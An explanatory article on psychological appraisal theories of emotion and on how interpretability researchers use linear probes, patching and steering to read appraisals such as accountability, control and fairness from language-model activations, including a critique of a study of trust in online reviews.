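# Appraisal theory and the interpretation of language models: which psychological constructs models encode, and why

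## Appraisal theory and how a model's activations are read

Appraisal theory is a family of psychological theories holding that an emotion follows from how a person evaluates an event in relation to their own concerns. Psychologists call this evaluation an appraisal. A noise downstairs at night may bring fear, annoyance or pleasure, depending on whether the person thinks it is a burglar, the cat or a daughter home early. Appraisal theorists break the evaluation down into a short list of questions: does this matter to what I want, does it help or hinder me, how sure am I of what is going on, who is responsible, can anyone do anything about it, and is it fair? Each question is an appraisal dimension, which researchers usually measure by asking people for a numerical rating.

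Researchers have also studied these questions in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. By 2023 they were asking the models to rate the appraisals in a text. Since 2025 they have also looked for appraisals in the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, and they have reported that some appraisals are easier to recover than others. To judge such a report, a reader needs to know what psychologists mean by an appraisal and what it takes to read one from a model.

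### From Arnold to Scherer

Ellsworth and Scherer (2003), in *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, trace the idea of appraisal back to Aristotle, Spinoza and Hume. The modern version begins with the psychologist Magda Arnold, who in 1960 introduced the word "appraisal" for evaluations that are direct, immediate and intuitive. On her account, an organism constantly checks whether a thing that matters to it is there or not, whether it will do good or harm, and how hard it will be to reach or escape. The result is a tendency to act, which the organism experiences as an emotion. Roseman, Spindel and Jose (1990), in *Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events*, laid out her scheme as a chart. A person feels anger when something harmful is present and difficult but they mean to overcome it. They feel fear when the harmful thing is not yet present and looks too difficult to handle, and dejection when it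 is present and too difficult.

Reisenzein (2006) gives Richard Lazarus most of the credit for making the approach popular. In 1966 Lazarus distinguished primary appraisal, which concerns what a situation implies for one's well-being, from secondary appraisal, which concerns one's ability to cope with it. He also held that people can reappraise an event, so that their emotion changes even though the facts remain the same.

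In the 1980s several researchers, working largely independently, turned the general idea into lists of dimensions with predictions attached. In a 1985 study of 15 emotions, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to recall a time when they had felt a particular emotion and rate the situation on eight proposed dimensions. *From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988) summarises the results in six dimensions: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention, certainty, "human agency" (whether oneself or someone else was responsible or in control) and "situational control" (whether people or impersonal circumstances were in charge). Almost every emotion had its own combination, although shame looked much like guilt, and anger much like contempt. Pleasantness accounted for the largest share of the variation across all 15 emotions, but it did little to separate one unpleasant emotion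 from another. Agency, meaning who or what the person held responsible, did the most to separate the unpleasant emotions.

Ira Roseman's theory is more like a grid, with an emotion for each combination of appraisals. His 1979 version had five appraisals: whether the person is seeking a reward or avoiding a punishment, whether it is present, whether the outcome is certain, whether the person deserves a good or bad outcome, and whether circumstances, another person or the self caused it. In 1984 he replaced deservingness with power, meaning whether people see themselves as weak or strong in the situation. The 1990 study found support for both appraisals.

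Klaus Scherer added the claim that appraisals are checks that run in a fixed sequence. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* describes four steps. The person first assesses whether the event is relevant to them, then what it implies for their well-being, then how well they can cope with it, and finally how compatible it is with their self-concept and with social norms. Ellsworth and Scherer stress that appraisals are often automatic and unconscious. According to *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013), other appraisal theorists find the fixed order too restrictive.

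Side by side, the lists overlap a good deal:

| What the person evaluates | Arnold (1960) | Roseman (1984) | Smith and Ellsworth (1985) | Scherer (1988) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad for me | beneficial or harmful | fits or frustrates a motive | pleasantness | pleasantness; help or hindrance to goals |
| How certain | present or absent | probability | certainty | outcome probability |
| Who or what is responsible | no such dimension | self, other person or circumstances | human agency; situational control | agent and motive |
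| Whether I can deal with it | easy, difficult or too difficult | weak or strong | merged with responsibility | control, power, adjustment |
| Fair or proper | no such dimension | dropped after 1979 | merged with responsibility | fit with standards |
| New or worth attention | no such dimension | only in the case of surprise | attention | novelty |

Moors and colleagues list goal relevance, goal conduciveness, certainty, accountability and control as the core dimensions on which theorists largely agree. Theorists disagree about what else to include. Scherer includes novelty, for example, but Lazarus does not, and only some theorists treat fairness as a separate dimension. Lazarus also holds that an event either furthers a goal or obstructs it, while Scherer and Ellsworth allow every degree in between. With only two values each, two dimensions can distinguish just four emotions. Covering the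 whole literature requires a much longer list. Zhan, Ong and Li (2023), in *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models*, adopted 24 dimensions from a meta-analysis, and they note that theorists have reached no consensus on which of them matter.

### One lost job, several emotions

Roseman's theory predicts that a woman who loses her job will feel sadness if she blames nobody, for instance because demand for the factory's product has collapsed and the whole site is closing. It predicts guilt if she missed one deadline after another and regards the dismissal as her own doing, and anger if she believes a manager pushed her out to make room for a friend. Losing the job is equally bad for her in each case, but the predicted emotion changes with who she thinks is responsible.

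Zhan and colleagues use the same event with slightly different labels. Being fired over one's own controllable mistakes could bring regret, and being fired unfairly through someone else's deliberate act could bring anger. They add a case in which the person feels relief at leaving a toxic workplace. Relief comes from a different dimension, goal conduciveness, since the dismissal now helps the person get what they want. The anger case changes both who caused the dismissal and whether it was fair.

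Ellsworth and Smith tested this on 240 Stanford undergraduates by reversing the 1985 procedure. Each student recalled an unpleasant experience that fitted an assigned appraisal, such as "someone else was responsible for what was happening", and then rated their emotions at the time from 1 to 9. The instructions contained no emotion words. Guilt averaged 5.00 when the students recalled being responsible or in control themselves and 2.97 when someone else had been. Anger averaged 4.51 and 5.80 respectively.

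The evidence for the theory's prediction about sadness is weak. As predicted, sadness averaged higher for events beyond anyone's control (6.91) than for events that some person had caused or controlled (5.50). But the events beyond anyone's control were also more unpleasant, more important and involved more obstacles. Once Ellsworth and Smith adjusted for the other appraisals, the averages were 6.19 and 5.52, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Blaming circumstances may therefore not be what makes people sad. The two may occur together because grave losses tend to be nobody's fault. The students' reported emotions also did not differ as the theory predicted between situations they had been certain about and situations they had been uncertain about.

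In the same study, Ellsworth and Smith also found that ratings of responsibility, control and fairness were correlated. They had expected the ratings to be separate because the concepts are logically distinct. For example, a driver who forgets the handbrake on a steep hill is responsible for what follows but has no control over it. The two fairness questions had an average correlation of .40 with the four questions on responsibility and control, about as strong as the correlation among those four (.41). When people recall something bad, those who say someone else did it also tend to say it was unfair. This matters for language models because a researcher who trains a fairness detector on ratings like these may get one that detects accountability instead.

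### Do appraisals cause emotions?

Roseman and his co-authors treat appraisals as causes of emotion, and they criticised Smith and Ellsworth for asking people what they thought while they were feeling the emotion. A person who is ashamed may expect to need a lot of effort because they now have a reputation to repair, but that expectation is a result of the shame. Roseman and his co-authors therefore asked about the event that had set off the emotion.

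Many appraisal theorists instead consider appraisals parts of the emotion. In Ellsworth and Scherer's account, the experience of fear is the feeling of high attention, unpleasantness and uncertainty about what is happening or whether one can cope, along with the accompanying bodily reactions. Ellsworth (2013), in *Appraisal Theory*, admits that her writings on causation have been unclear because her thoughts are. She doubts that appraisals must be either causes or parts of emotion, and compares them to water, which causes a seed to become a plant and is also an essential component of the plant. Part of the difficulty is that influence runs in both directions. For example, angry people are more likely than others to attribute new events to human agents. Scherer and Moors (2019), in *The Emotion Process*, draw most of the arrows in their model of emotion as double-headed.

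A correlation between appraisal ratings and emotion ratings does not show whether appraisals influence emotions or the reverse. Researchers face the same problem when they find both represented inside a model.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of its training consists of predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text.

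Each layer performs two operations. The first is attention, which mixes information from earlier positions in the text into the current one. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" occurred earlier. Attention in a layer is the joint work of several attention heads. Each head has its own learned weights, so different heads can draw on different earlier words. The second operation is a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to what was there before:

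$$\mathbf{h}^{(l)} = \mathbf{h}^{(l-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(l)} + \mathbf{m}^{(l)}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^{(l)}$ is the vector at one position after layer $l$ (the "hidden state"), $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}$ is the output of attention, and $\mathbf{m}^{(l)}$ is the output of the feed-forward network. The notation is from Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. All three are activations, which are lists of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and word position. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers who want to know what drives an answer therefore tend to look at that position.

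### The linear probe

None of the numbers in an activation comes with a label such as "certainty" or "fairness". A linear probe is a simple way to find out whether a quantity like that is in there anyway. The researcher collects texts for which people have rated the event, say for how much control the writer had, runs each text through the model, and saves the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at a chosen layer. The probe predicts the rating $\hat{r}$ as a weighted sum of the activation's $d$ numbers plus a constant:

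$$\hat{r} = \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{x} + b = v_1x_1 + v_2x_2 + \dots + v_dx_d + b$$

For an activation of three numbers, (0.5, −1, 2), with weights of (2, 1, 1.5) and a constant of 3, the predicted rating is (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (2 × 1.5) + 3 = 6. Real activations usually have a thousand numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same. Training the probe, which leaves the language model unchanged, means choosing the weights and constant that bring the predictions as close as possible to the human ratings, typically by minimising the squared errors.

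Many labels are yes or no: the writer blames someone, or does not. For these the probe passes the same weighted sum through the logistic function, which squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. To choose among several emotions, a researcher gives each emotion its own set of weights and picks the emotion with the highest score.

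A probe with a thousand weights can usually reproduce the ratings of 500 texts exactly, even if the ratings have been randomly shuffled. Its performance on the texts it was trained on is therefore almost no evidence that the activations encode what was rated. Researchers instead score the probe on held-out texts, which were not used in training, and decodability means this held-out performance. They also need to compare held-out accuracy with the base rate. If 85% of the texts are labeled "yes", a probe that always predicts "yes" is right 85% of the time without using any information from the activations.

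Tak and colleagues trained probes of this kind on ten open models from five families, using short descriptions of emotional events. The writer of each description had labelled their own emotion from a list of 13. In the smallest Llama model, which has 16 layers, the probes' held-out accuracy rose up to layer 10 and then levelled off. The other models showed much the same pattern, and the emotion became readable around the middle layers. The analysis covered only texts on which the model's answer matched the writer's label, which is sensible for studying how models identify emotions correctly but leaves their errors unexamined.

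### Present or used?

A good held-out score for a probe of accountability shows that a weighted sum of the activation can extract information about accountability, but the model's answer may not depend on that information. Texts in which someone else is to blame probably contain words like "boss" and "he" more often than other texts, so a probe could partly predict accountability from an activation that merely registers such words.

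To show that a model uses the information in an activation, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. One method is activation patching. Tak and colleagues ran a model on a text with one emotion, saved the activations at the last position, and pasted them into the model's run on a text with another emotion. Then they checked whether the model's answer switched to the first text's emotion. In the 16-layer Llama model, pasting hidden states from early layers did nothing, but from about layer 10 on it transferred the emotion with a high success rate. Success near the end is expected, because the last hidden state determines the output. Pasting attention outputs is more informative, because it worked only around layers 9 to 11.

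Information can be present in a model's activations without the model using it. Probes recovered the emotion from the feed-forward outputs about as well as from the hidden states, but pasting those outputs transferred the emotion only in a band of middle layers. Similarly, Tak and colleagues could read appraisals best towards the final layers, but changing them there had no effect on the emotion the model named.

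That last experiment used steering, in which the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activation instead of replacing the activation wholesale:

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \beta\,\mathbf{u}$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1 and points in the chosen direction, which often comes from a probe's weights. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative $\beta$ pushes the opposite way. Steering is more selective than patching, because patching carries over everything in the activation along with the emotion. But a large enough $\beta$ can produce activations that no ordinary text would, and the output then shows what the model does under unnatural conditions. A successful push also doesn't settle how appraisals and emotions relate to each other inside the model. Tak and colleagues concede that appraisals there may merely correlate with emotions, or that emotions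 may influence appraisals instead.

### Why look for appraisals at all?

Researchers could probe for emotion names directly, as Tak and colleagues also did, or for valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how worked up). One problem with names is that there are so many. *Temporal Unfolding of Micro-valences in Facial Expression* points out that many languages have several hundred emotion terms, and a lot of them are near-synonyms. To get a clean set of emotions for testing language models, Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, cut a standard list of 27 down to ten. They merged pairs such as anger and annoyance, and kept emotions that differed in accountability, certainty or control. In effect, they used appraisals to sort the names. Five appraisal dimensions with only three levels each already allow 243 combinations, but appraisals may not distinguish emotions that finely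 in practice. Ellsworth herself says that the theory leads to "the right branch of the emotional tree, but not to the right twig".

Valence and arousal use even fewer dimensions, only two, but they lose too much information. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and agitated, and Ellsworth and Scherer argue that nobody can tell them apart without knowing how the person interprets the situation. Appraisals also suit texts that describe events without naming a feeling. Klinger and Weber (2026), in *Emotions and Appraisals in Human and AI-Generated Song Lyrics about Queer Lives*, used an emotion model to compare AI-generated songs with human ones. Among songs without a queer topic, joy appeared in 25 percentage points more of the AI stanzas. A valence score would have partly shown this difference. The appraisal scores also showed that events in the AI songs were less often caused by other people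 (0.18 lower on a scale from 0 to 1) and more under the singer's own control (0.10 higher).

The best reason to look for appraisals in a model is that they make steering a real test. If a researcher finds an "anger" direction, pushes along it and gets more anger, the result is close to circular. By contrast, appraisal theory predicts that pushing along a direction for someone else's responsibility will shift the model towards anger, and that pushing towards one's own responsibility will produce guilt. The model could fail to do either. A failure would still need careful interpretation, because some of the theory's predictions have more support than others in studies of people. If raising uncertainty in a model did not produce fear, the probe or the model might be at fault, but Ellsworth and Smith's students did not show that effect either.

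## Five appraisals and how ratings of them become labels

A probe can only be as specific as the question that raters answered to produce its labels. For example, a probe trained to detect control will learn different things depending on whether raters were asked who could influence the event, who had caused it, or how helpless they felt. Psychologists have asked all of these questions, sometimes under the same name.

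A meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, helps sort out the names. In *Supplementary Online Materials for Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (2024), Yeo and Ong grouped the measures from 251 reports into 47 appraisal dimensions. They then cut these to the 24 that Zhan and colleagues had adopted from an earlier version, and wrote a recommended question with a nine-point scale for each. They chose the 24 by definition and amount of evidence, but did not test statistically whether people's ratings on them are separate.

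The table lists their questions, slightly shortened, beside those from *The PEACE-Reviews dataset* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2023), which people answered about things they had bought. Every question begins "To what extent".

| Appraisal | Yeo and Ong | Yeo and Jaidka |
|---|---|---|
| Goal relevance | was the situation relevant to your concerns and goals? | was the situation relevant to what you wanted? |
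| Certainty | were you certain about what was happening? | did you understand what was happening? |
| Accountability | were you responsible for causing the situation? | were you responsible for what was happening? |
| Control | were you able to control what was happening? | did you have control over the situation? |
| Fairness | was the situation fair? | was the situation fair? |

Accountability and control each have two more versions, one about other people and one about circumstances beyond anyone's control, so the five constructs produce nine ratings.

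### Telling each appraisal from its neighbour

Goal relevance is how much an event matters to what a person wants, for good or ill. Goal conduciveness is whether the event helps or hinders what the person wants. A scan that confirms a diagnosis the patient has been dreading is highly relevant but low in conduciveness. Disasters and triumphs should therefore both score high on a relevance scale, and trivial events should score low.

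Certainty is how sure the person is about what is happening or will happen, while expectedness is whether they expected it. When the lights go on at a surprise party, the guest of honour knows at once what is happening but didn't expect it. Conversely, a letter from a court can arrive on the promised day and make no sense to the person who opens it. Yeo and Ong also separate certainty about the present from "future predictability", so their certainty question doesn't cover what will happen next.

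Accountability concerns who or what caused the event, and control concerns who or what can influence it or its outcome. The driver who forgot the handbrake was accountable but had no control, whereas a firefighter has some control over a fire she did not start. Yeo and Ong also counted agency, attribution and blame as accountability, because the questionnaires they read rarely distinguished between them. Some of those questionnaires were not neutral. For example, one measure of other people's accountability included questions about feeling attacked and disrespected, which is close to asking people whether they were angry.

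Fairness is whether the person sees the event or its outcome as just. It differs from pleasantness, though the two are easy to confuse because people tend to dislike being wronged. A raffle winner can enjoy her prize even if she knows that her cousin rigged the draw, and a parking fine can be unpleasant but fair. Yeo and Ong also put deservingness, legitimacy and justice under fairness. They thought fairness could arguably belong under social or personal norms, but kept it separate because so many studies measure it separately.

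### Which emotions go with which appraisals

Yeo and Ong averaged the correlations between each appraisal and each emotion. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two ratings have no linear relationship. The number of studies is in brackets, and a dagger marks an average not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Emotion | Goal relevance | Certainty | Accountability: self | Accountability: other | Control: self | Fairness |
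|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | .25 (23) | −.16† (14) | .05† (25) | .37 (49) | −.12 (30) | −.39 (31) |
| Fear | .27 (13) | −.28 (7) | .22 (11) | .07† (12) | −.30 (18) | −.20 (9) |
| Sadness | .32 (11) | −.29 (5) | .14 (13) | .11 (15) | −.27 (15) | −.45 (1) |
| Guilt | .06† (11) | −.38 (3) | .41 (21) | −.01† (16) | −.05† (8) | −.07 (11) |
| Shame | −.09† (4) | no studies | .38 (11) | −.05† (8) | −.26 (12) | −.09 (11) |
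| Joy | .14† (10) | .32 (8) | .20 (6) | .01† (8) | .39 (12) | .55 (7) |
| Pride | .15 (4) | .23 (3) | .39 (10) | −.05† (8) | .28 (13) | .11† (3) |

The accountability ratings match what appraisal theory predicts. Anger goes with holding someone else responsible and guilt with holding oneself responsible, and neither is clearly linked to the other kind of accountability. Pride, though pleasant, follows the same pattern as guilt. Gratitude, which is not in the table, goes with holding someone else responsible (.26).

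In the same data, accountability and control relate differently to shame and to anger, so merging them is a mistake. People who feel ashamed tend to hold themselves responsible (.38) but to feel that they have little control (−.26). Anger correlates at .37 with other people's responsibility and at −.01 with other people's control, although only six studies measured the latter. A label that mixed the two would blur the difference that separates anger from other unpleasant emotions.

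Relevance and conduciveness also relate differently to emotions, as they should given their definitions. Anger and sadness rise with relevance, but both correlate at −.31 with conduciveness. Joy has no clear relation to relevance but correlates strongly with conduciveness (.56).

Ellsworth and Smith did not find a link between fear and uncertainty among their students, but Yeo and Ong found one when they pooled seven studies. In the pooled data, sadness is just as strongly linked to uncertainty, and guilt perhaps more so. Uncertainty seems to go with feeling bad in general, so on these figures it would be a poor way to identify fear. Expectedness shows no clear relation to anger (.00), fear (−.09) or sadness (.14), which is some evidence that people distinguish it from certainty.

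The evidence that fairness is separate from pleasantness is weaker. Anger correlates at −.39 with fairness and −.42 with pleasantness, and joy correlates at .55 with fairness and .64 with pleasantness. Fear distinguishes the two better, because it correlates more strongly with pleasantness (−.40) than with fairness (−.20).

None of these links is strong enough to infer an emotion from a single appraisal. A correlation of .37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in ratings (.37 squared). The correlations also vary widely between studies. For anger and other people's accountability, Yeo and Ong estimate a standard deviation between studies of .24, so the true correlation could plausibly be near zero in some settings and above .6 in others. A modest link between accountability and anger inside a model would therefore be about as strong as the link in people.

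### Two collections of rated events

Two collections of rated texts supply most of what follows.

The larger collection is crowd-enVENT. In *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2023) asked native English speakers online to describe an event that had made them feel a particular emotion, and to rate how they had evaluated it at the time. The collection has 6,600 descriptions, each rated from 1 to 5 on 21 appraisals. The writers chose their emotion from a list of twelve plus "no emotion". Tak and colleagues, who used the collection for their probes, report 6,800 descriptions and 23 appraisals, but Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, give the same figures as the original paper.

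Troiano and her co-authors explain the purpose of the ratings with two sentences, "the tyrant passed away" and "my dog passed away". The wording is almost the same and neither names a feeling, yet most readers would guess relief from the first and sadness from the second. Because the researchers asked for particular emotions, the collection does not show how often people feel wronged or out of control in everyday life.

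The other collection, PEACE-Reviews, covers only experiences with expensive products or services. Yeo and Jaidka recruited 700 people in the United States and had each recall one good and one bad experience, for a total of 1,400 accounts. The participants named their main emotion, answered six open questions, and then rated 20 appraisals from 1 to 7 or marked them as not applicable. Disappointment was the main emotion in 32% of accounts, joy in 19%, and anger in only 5%.

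Although they are called reviews, these texts are answers to set questions, unlike the reviews people post online. Yeo and Jaidka compared the two formats in a pilot with 18 participants. The answers to set questions were longer than the free-form reviews (150 words on average against 62) and contained more about how the writer had evaluated the purchase, so they used set questions for the full dataset. They asked directly whether the product was important to the writer, whether it was what they wanted, whether the experience was pleasant and whether everything had turned out as expected. They did not ask who was responsible, who had control, or whether the situation was fair or easy to understand. A writer might still mention these when explaining the emotion, but of the five constructs, only goal relevance had a question more or less devoted to it.

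Yeo and Jaidka sorted the ratings into low, medium and high, without stating the cutoffs. The last column gives the share of all answers that were "not applicable".

| Appraisal | Low (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) | Not applicable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal relevance | 33.3 | 32.6 | 34.3 | 3.1 |
| Certainty | 16.3 | 42.0 | 41.6 | 5.1 |
| Accountability: self | misprint | misprint | misprint | 4.9 |
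| Accountability: other | 39.8 | 40.4 | 19.8 | 11.8 |
| Accountability: circumstances | 59.4 | 34.4 | 6.2 | 16.4 |
| Control: self | 34.4 | 45.1 | 20.5 | 2.1 |
| Control: other | 50.7 | 38.2 | 11.1 | 14.2 |
| Control: circumstances | 59.8 | 34.4 | 5.8 | 14.1 |
| Fairness | 37.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 5.7 |

The published row for one's own accountability has only two numbers, and one of them is the "not applicable" share again. The distribution of ratings varies widely among the other appraisals. Ratings of goal relevance split into almost equal thirds, but hardly any buyers thought circumstances were strongly responsible for a purchase or in control of it. Most buyers felt they understood what was going on.

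A more serious problem is that some of these ratings seem to measure something other than the intended appraisal. An expensive purchase that goes wrong is, by definition, highly relevant to the buyer's goals. But buyers who mainly felt anger rated goal relevance at only 2.86 out of 7 on average, and disappointed buyers rated it at 2.92, while joyful buyers rated it at 6.46. One would expect this pattern from goal conduciveness, for which the averages were 2.43, 2.27 and 6.46. The relevance ratings also contradict the meta-analysis, in which anger rises with relevance. The likely cause is the wording, since many people who were asked whether a broken appliance was "relevant to what you wanted" probably answered that it was not what they wanted.

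Fairness has a similar problem. Across the eight emotions in the dataset, its average rating is always within 0.34 points of the average for pleasantness. Angry buyers averaged 2.49 for fairness and 2.46 for pleasantness, and surprised buyers averaged 5.13 for both. Some of the published figures may be copying errors, because joy has the same average for relevance, conduciveness and pleasantness to two decimal places, and so does pride. The figures for the unpleasant emotions do differ, and they show much the same pattern. The averages could hide some buyers who found a good purchase unfair, but not many. The study's design adds to the overlap, because every participant described one good and one bad experience. A probe trained on "fairness" or "goal relevance" from these accounts could therefore do well by detecting whether the buyer was pleased.

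### Whose rating is the target?

A woman might write that her new laptop failed after a month and that the shop replaced it after a long argument. She might rate the fairness of the situation as 3 out of 7. A researcher has to decide whether that 3 is the right number to predict before using it as a label.

A first-person rating comes from the person who lived the event, and a third-person rating comes from someone who only reads about it. Yeo and Jaidka argue that the first measures the experience itself and the second measures other people's perception of it, and that readers may differ from writers in which appraisals they apply and how strongly. The woman may know that she ignored a warning about the battery, and so judge the shop less harshly than a reader would if her account left the warning out.

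If a probe fails to predict first-person ratings, the model may lack the relevant concept, or the text may lack the relevant fact. Yeo and Jaidka faced this ambiguity when they trained four language models to predict whether writers' ratings were low, medium or high. The best accuracy was 68% for fairness and 47% for other people's accountability, where always answering "medium" would have been right about 40% of the time. The low accuracy for accountability surprised them because they had expected words such as "waiter" and "they" to indicate who was accountable. But they had not asked the writers who was responsible, so many accounts may not say.

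Third-person ratings avoid this problem, since the reader and the model have the same text. But readers fill gaps in the text with what people usually feel in such a situation. A probe that predicts readers' ratings well may therefore show that a model encodes the common view of an event rather than how a particular person saw it. Researchers who test models' answers about appraisals, as *CAREBench* (2026) does, must also choose between the two kinds of ratings.

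Some studies combine writers' ratings with readers' ratings. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) used the PEACE-Reviews accounts with appraisals from the writers and trustworthiness ratings from readers. Yeo and Jaidka's 2023 paper does not mention the trustworthiness ratings. When the 2026 study compares fairness with trustworthiness, it compares what a buyer thought of a purchase with what a stranger thought of the buyer's account.

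### How far do raters agree?

Troiano and her co-authors had five readers rate each of 1,200 descriptions in crowd-enVENT, so the readers' ratings can be compared with the writers' own. Readers named the emotion that the writer had reported only about half the time. That is far better than chance, which is about one in 13, and some of the wrong answers were close, such as shame for guilt. Still, the text is often not enough to infer the writer's label with confidence, and such noisy labels lower a probe's score even when the model interprets the text well.

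Similarly, the worst of the models that Tak and colleagues studied agreed with the writer on about 2,700 texts, roughly two in five. Tak and colleagues probed only the texts with such agreement, which are probably the ones where the writer's feelings are easiest to infer. Appraisals may also be easier to infer from these texts, so a probe may score higher on them than it would on the whole collection.

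Averaging ratings from several readers reduces their independent errors. If each rating is a shared understanding of the text plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the average of five ratings has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45 points. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the readers share. Five strangers who have never heard about the battery warning will agree with one another and still misjudge how the woman saw the matter. Researchers cannot average the writer's own rating, because there is only one writer.

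Readers can also agree more without understanding the text better. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021) compares readers who saw only the text with readers who also knew which emotion the writer had felt. Knowing the emotion made the appraisal ratings more consistent. It may have helped readers picture the event correctly, but a reader who knows that the writer felt guilty can also infer "responsible" from the word "guilt", with little help from the text. If a researcher trains a probe on such ratings and finds that the model links responsibility with guilt, part of that link may have come from telling readers the emotion.

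### Where to cut the scale

Many probes require yes-or-no labels, so the researcher has to split the rating scale. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka coded ratings below 3 as "no" and ratings of 3 or above as "yes". They describe the scale as running from 1 to 5, so neutral ratings at the midpoint, 3, were labelled "yes".

The 2023 paper, however, describes a 1-to-7 appraisal scale. If the cut applied to those original ratings, the woman with the laptop is a positive example of fairness, even though her rating of 3 is on the unfair side of the midpoint, 4. If the researchers first converted the ratings to five points, her label depends on how they did it, which the paper does not explain. It also does not say what happened to the "not applicable" answers, which make up as much as 16% of answers for some appraisals.

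The same cutoff can mean different things for different appraisals. On the scales that Yeo and Ong recommend, control runs from "not at all" to "completely", so a middle rating means that the person had some control, and "yes" is a reasonable label. Fairness runs from completely unfair through neutral to completely fair, so a middle rating means neither fair nor unfair, and labeling it "fair" misrepresents the answer.

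The choice also determines how many examples carry each label. Suppose 100 people each rate the fairness of one event from 1 to 5, and 20 answer 1, 15 answer 2, 30 answer 3, 20 answer 4 and 15 answer 5. Counting the 3s as "yes" gives 65 fair events, and counting them as "no" gives 35. Dropping them leaves 35 of each but removes the 30 ambiguous cases, which are presumably the hardest. In PEACE-Reviews, if "low" corresponds to ratings below 3, the cut labels about 84% of the accounts as certain but only 40% as controlled by circumstances, so a probe that always predicted "yes" would be far more accurate on certainty.

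Researchers can avoid the cut by training a probe to predict the full rating, or by asking annotators for a yes or no from the start. Hofmann, Troiano and colleagues (2020) took the second approach in *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text*, where they built what they describe as the first collection of event descriptions with appraisal labels. Their annotators decided, for example, whether the writer had been certain about what was happening and whether the writer had been responsible. With yes-or-no questions, however, each annotator has to decide how much certainty is enough for a yes, and the data don't show which threshold they used.

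## Which appraisals can be read: a study of trust in online reviews

*Do You Trust Me?*, which Yeo and colleagues submitted on 17 December 2025, is mainly about whether a language model's activations on a review show if readers found that review trustworthy. To see what else those activations contain, they also ranked appraisals by how well linear probes could recover them from three models. Fairness, certainty and accountability for oneself ranked near the top, and control by circumstances near the bottom.

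The study's evidence that trust can be read from the models is fairly good. Its evidence for the ranking of appraisals is much weaker, because the score used to rank them depends heavily on how many reviews have each label.

### One probe for every attention head

The texts were the 1,400 PEACE-Reviews accounts of expensive purchases, with appraisal ratings from the buyers and trust ratings from strangers. In *Understanding Annotator Perception*, Yeo and Jaidka describe recruiting 365 people to give the trust ratings through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two people rated each account, and Yeo and Jaidka averaged their ratings. An average of two ratings is still noisy, and the paper gives no figure for how closely the two raters agreed, so it is unclear how accurate a trust probe could be at best.

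The same readers also rated the appraisals and emotions. Yeo and colleagues describe their appraisal labels as the buyers' own, but the labels are on a five-point scale and the buyers used a seven-point one, so it is somewhat unclear which ratings they used for the probes.

Yeo and colleagues used three small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. All three were instruction-tuned, meaning that after learning to predict text, they were trained further to follow requests. The researchers told each model that it was an evaluator trained to assess whether a review seems trustworthy, gave it the review, and asked for one word, "high" or "low". They saved the activations at the last token, just before the model would give its answer.

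Yeo and colleagues trained a separate logistic probe for each attention head to predict whether readers had found a review trustworthy, using the 128 numbers the head produces at the last position. They trained each probe on 80% of the reviews and tested it on the other 20%, about 280 reviews. Llama and Mistral each have 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), and Qwen has 784 (28 layers of 28).

Before training any probes, the researchers compared the average size of each head's activations on trustworthy and untrustworthy reviews. They report clear differences, concentrated in the last layers of Qwen and the middle and late layers of Mistral, and spread throughout Llama. However, they rescaled the differences so that the largest in each model was 1, which means that even a random split of the reviews would produce a head with a difference of 1. They report no comparison with a random split, so the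 probes are better evidence.

### How well trust can be read

The table gives the percentage of reviews classified correctly. The "own answer" columns are based on the word the model gave when prompted, before and after Yeo and colleagues trained it further on the trust labels.

| Model | Own answer | Own answer after fine-tuning | Best linear probe | Best nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 64.8 |
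| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.1 | 63.3 | 61.8 | 65.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8 | 66.2 | 66.9 | 67.6 |

The paper doesn't state how many reviews counted as trustworthy, but its scores for each class and their average weighted by class size imply about 55%. Always answering "high" would therefore be right about 55% of the time. The original Llama and Qwen barely beat that with their own answers, while the best probes beat it by 7 to 12 points.

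Llama and Qwen did poorly partly because they labeled too few reviews trustworthy. The published scores imply that Qwen gave that label to only about 26% of the reviews and Llama to about 39%. Mistral's share, about 54%, was close to the readers' share.

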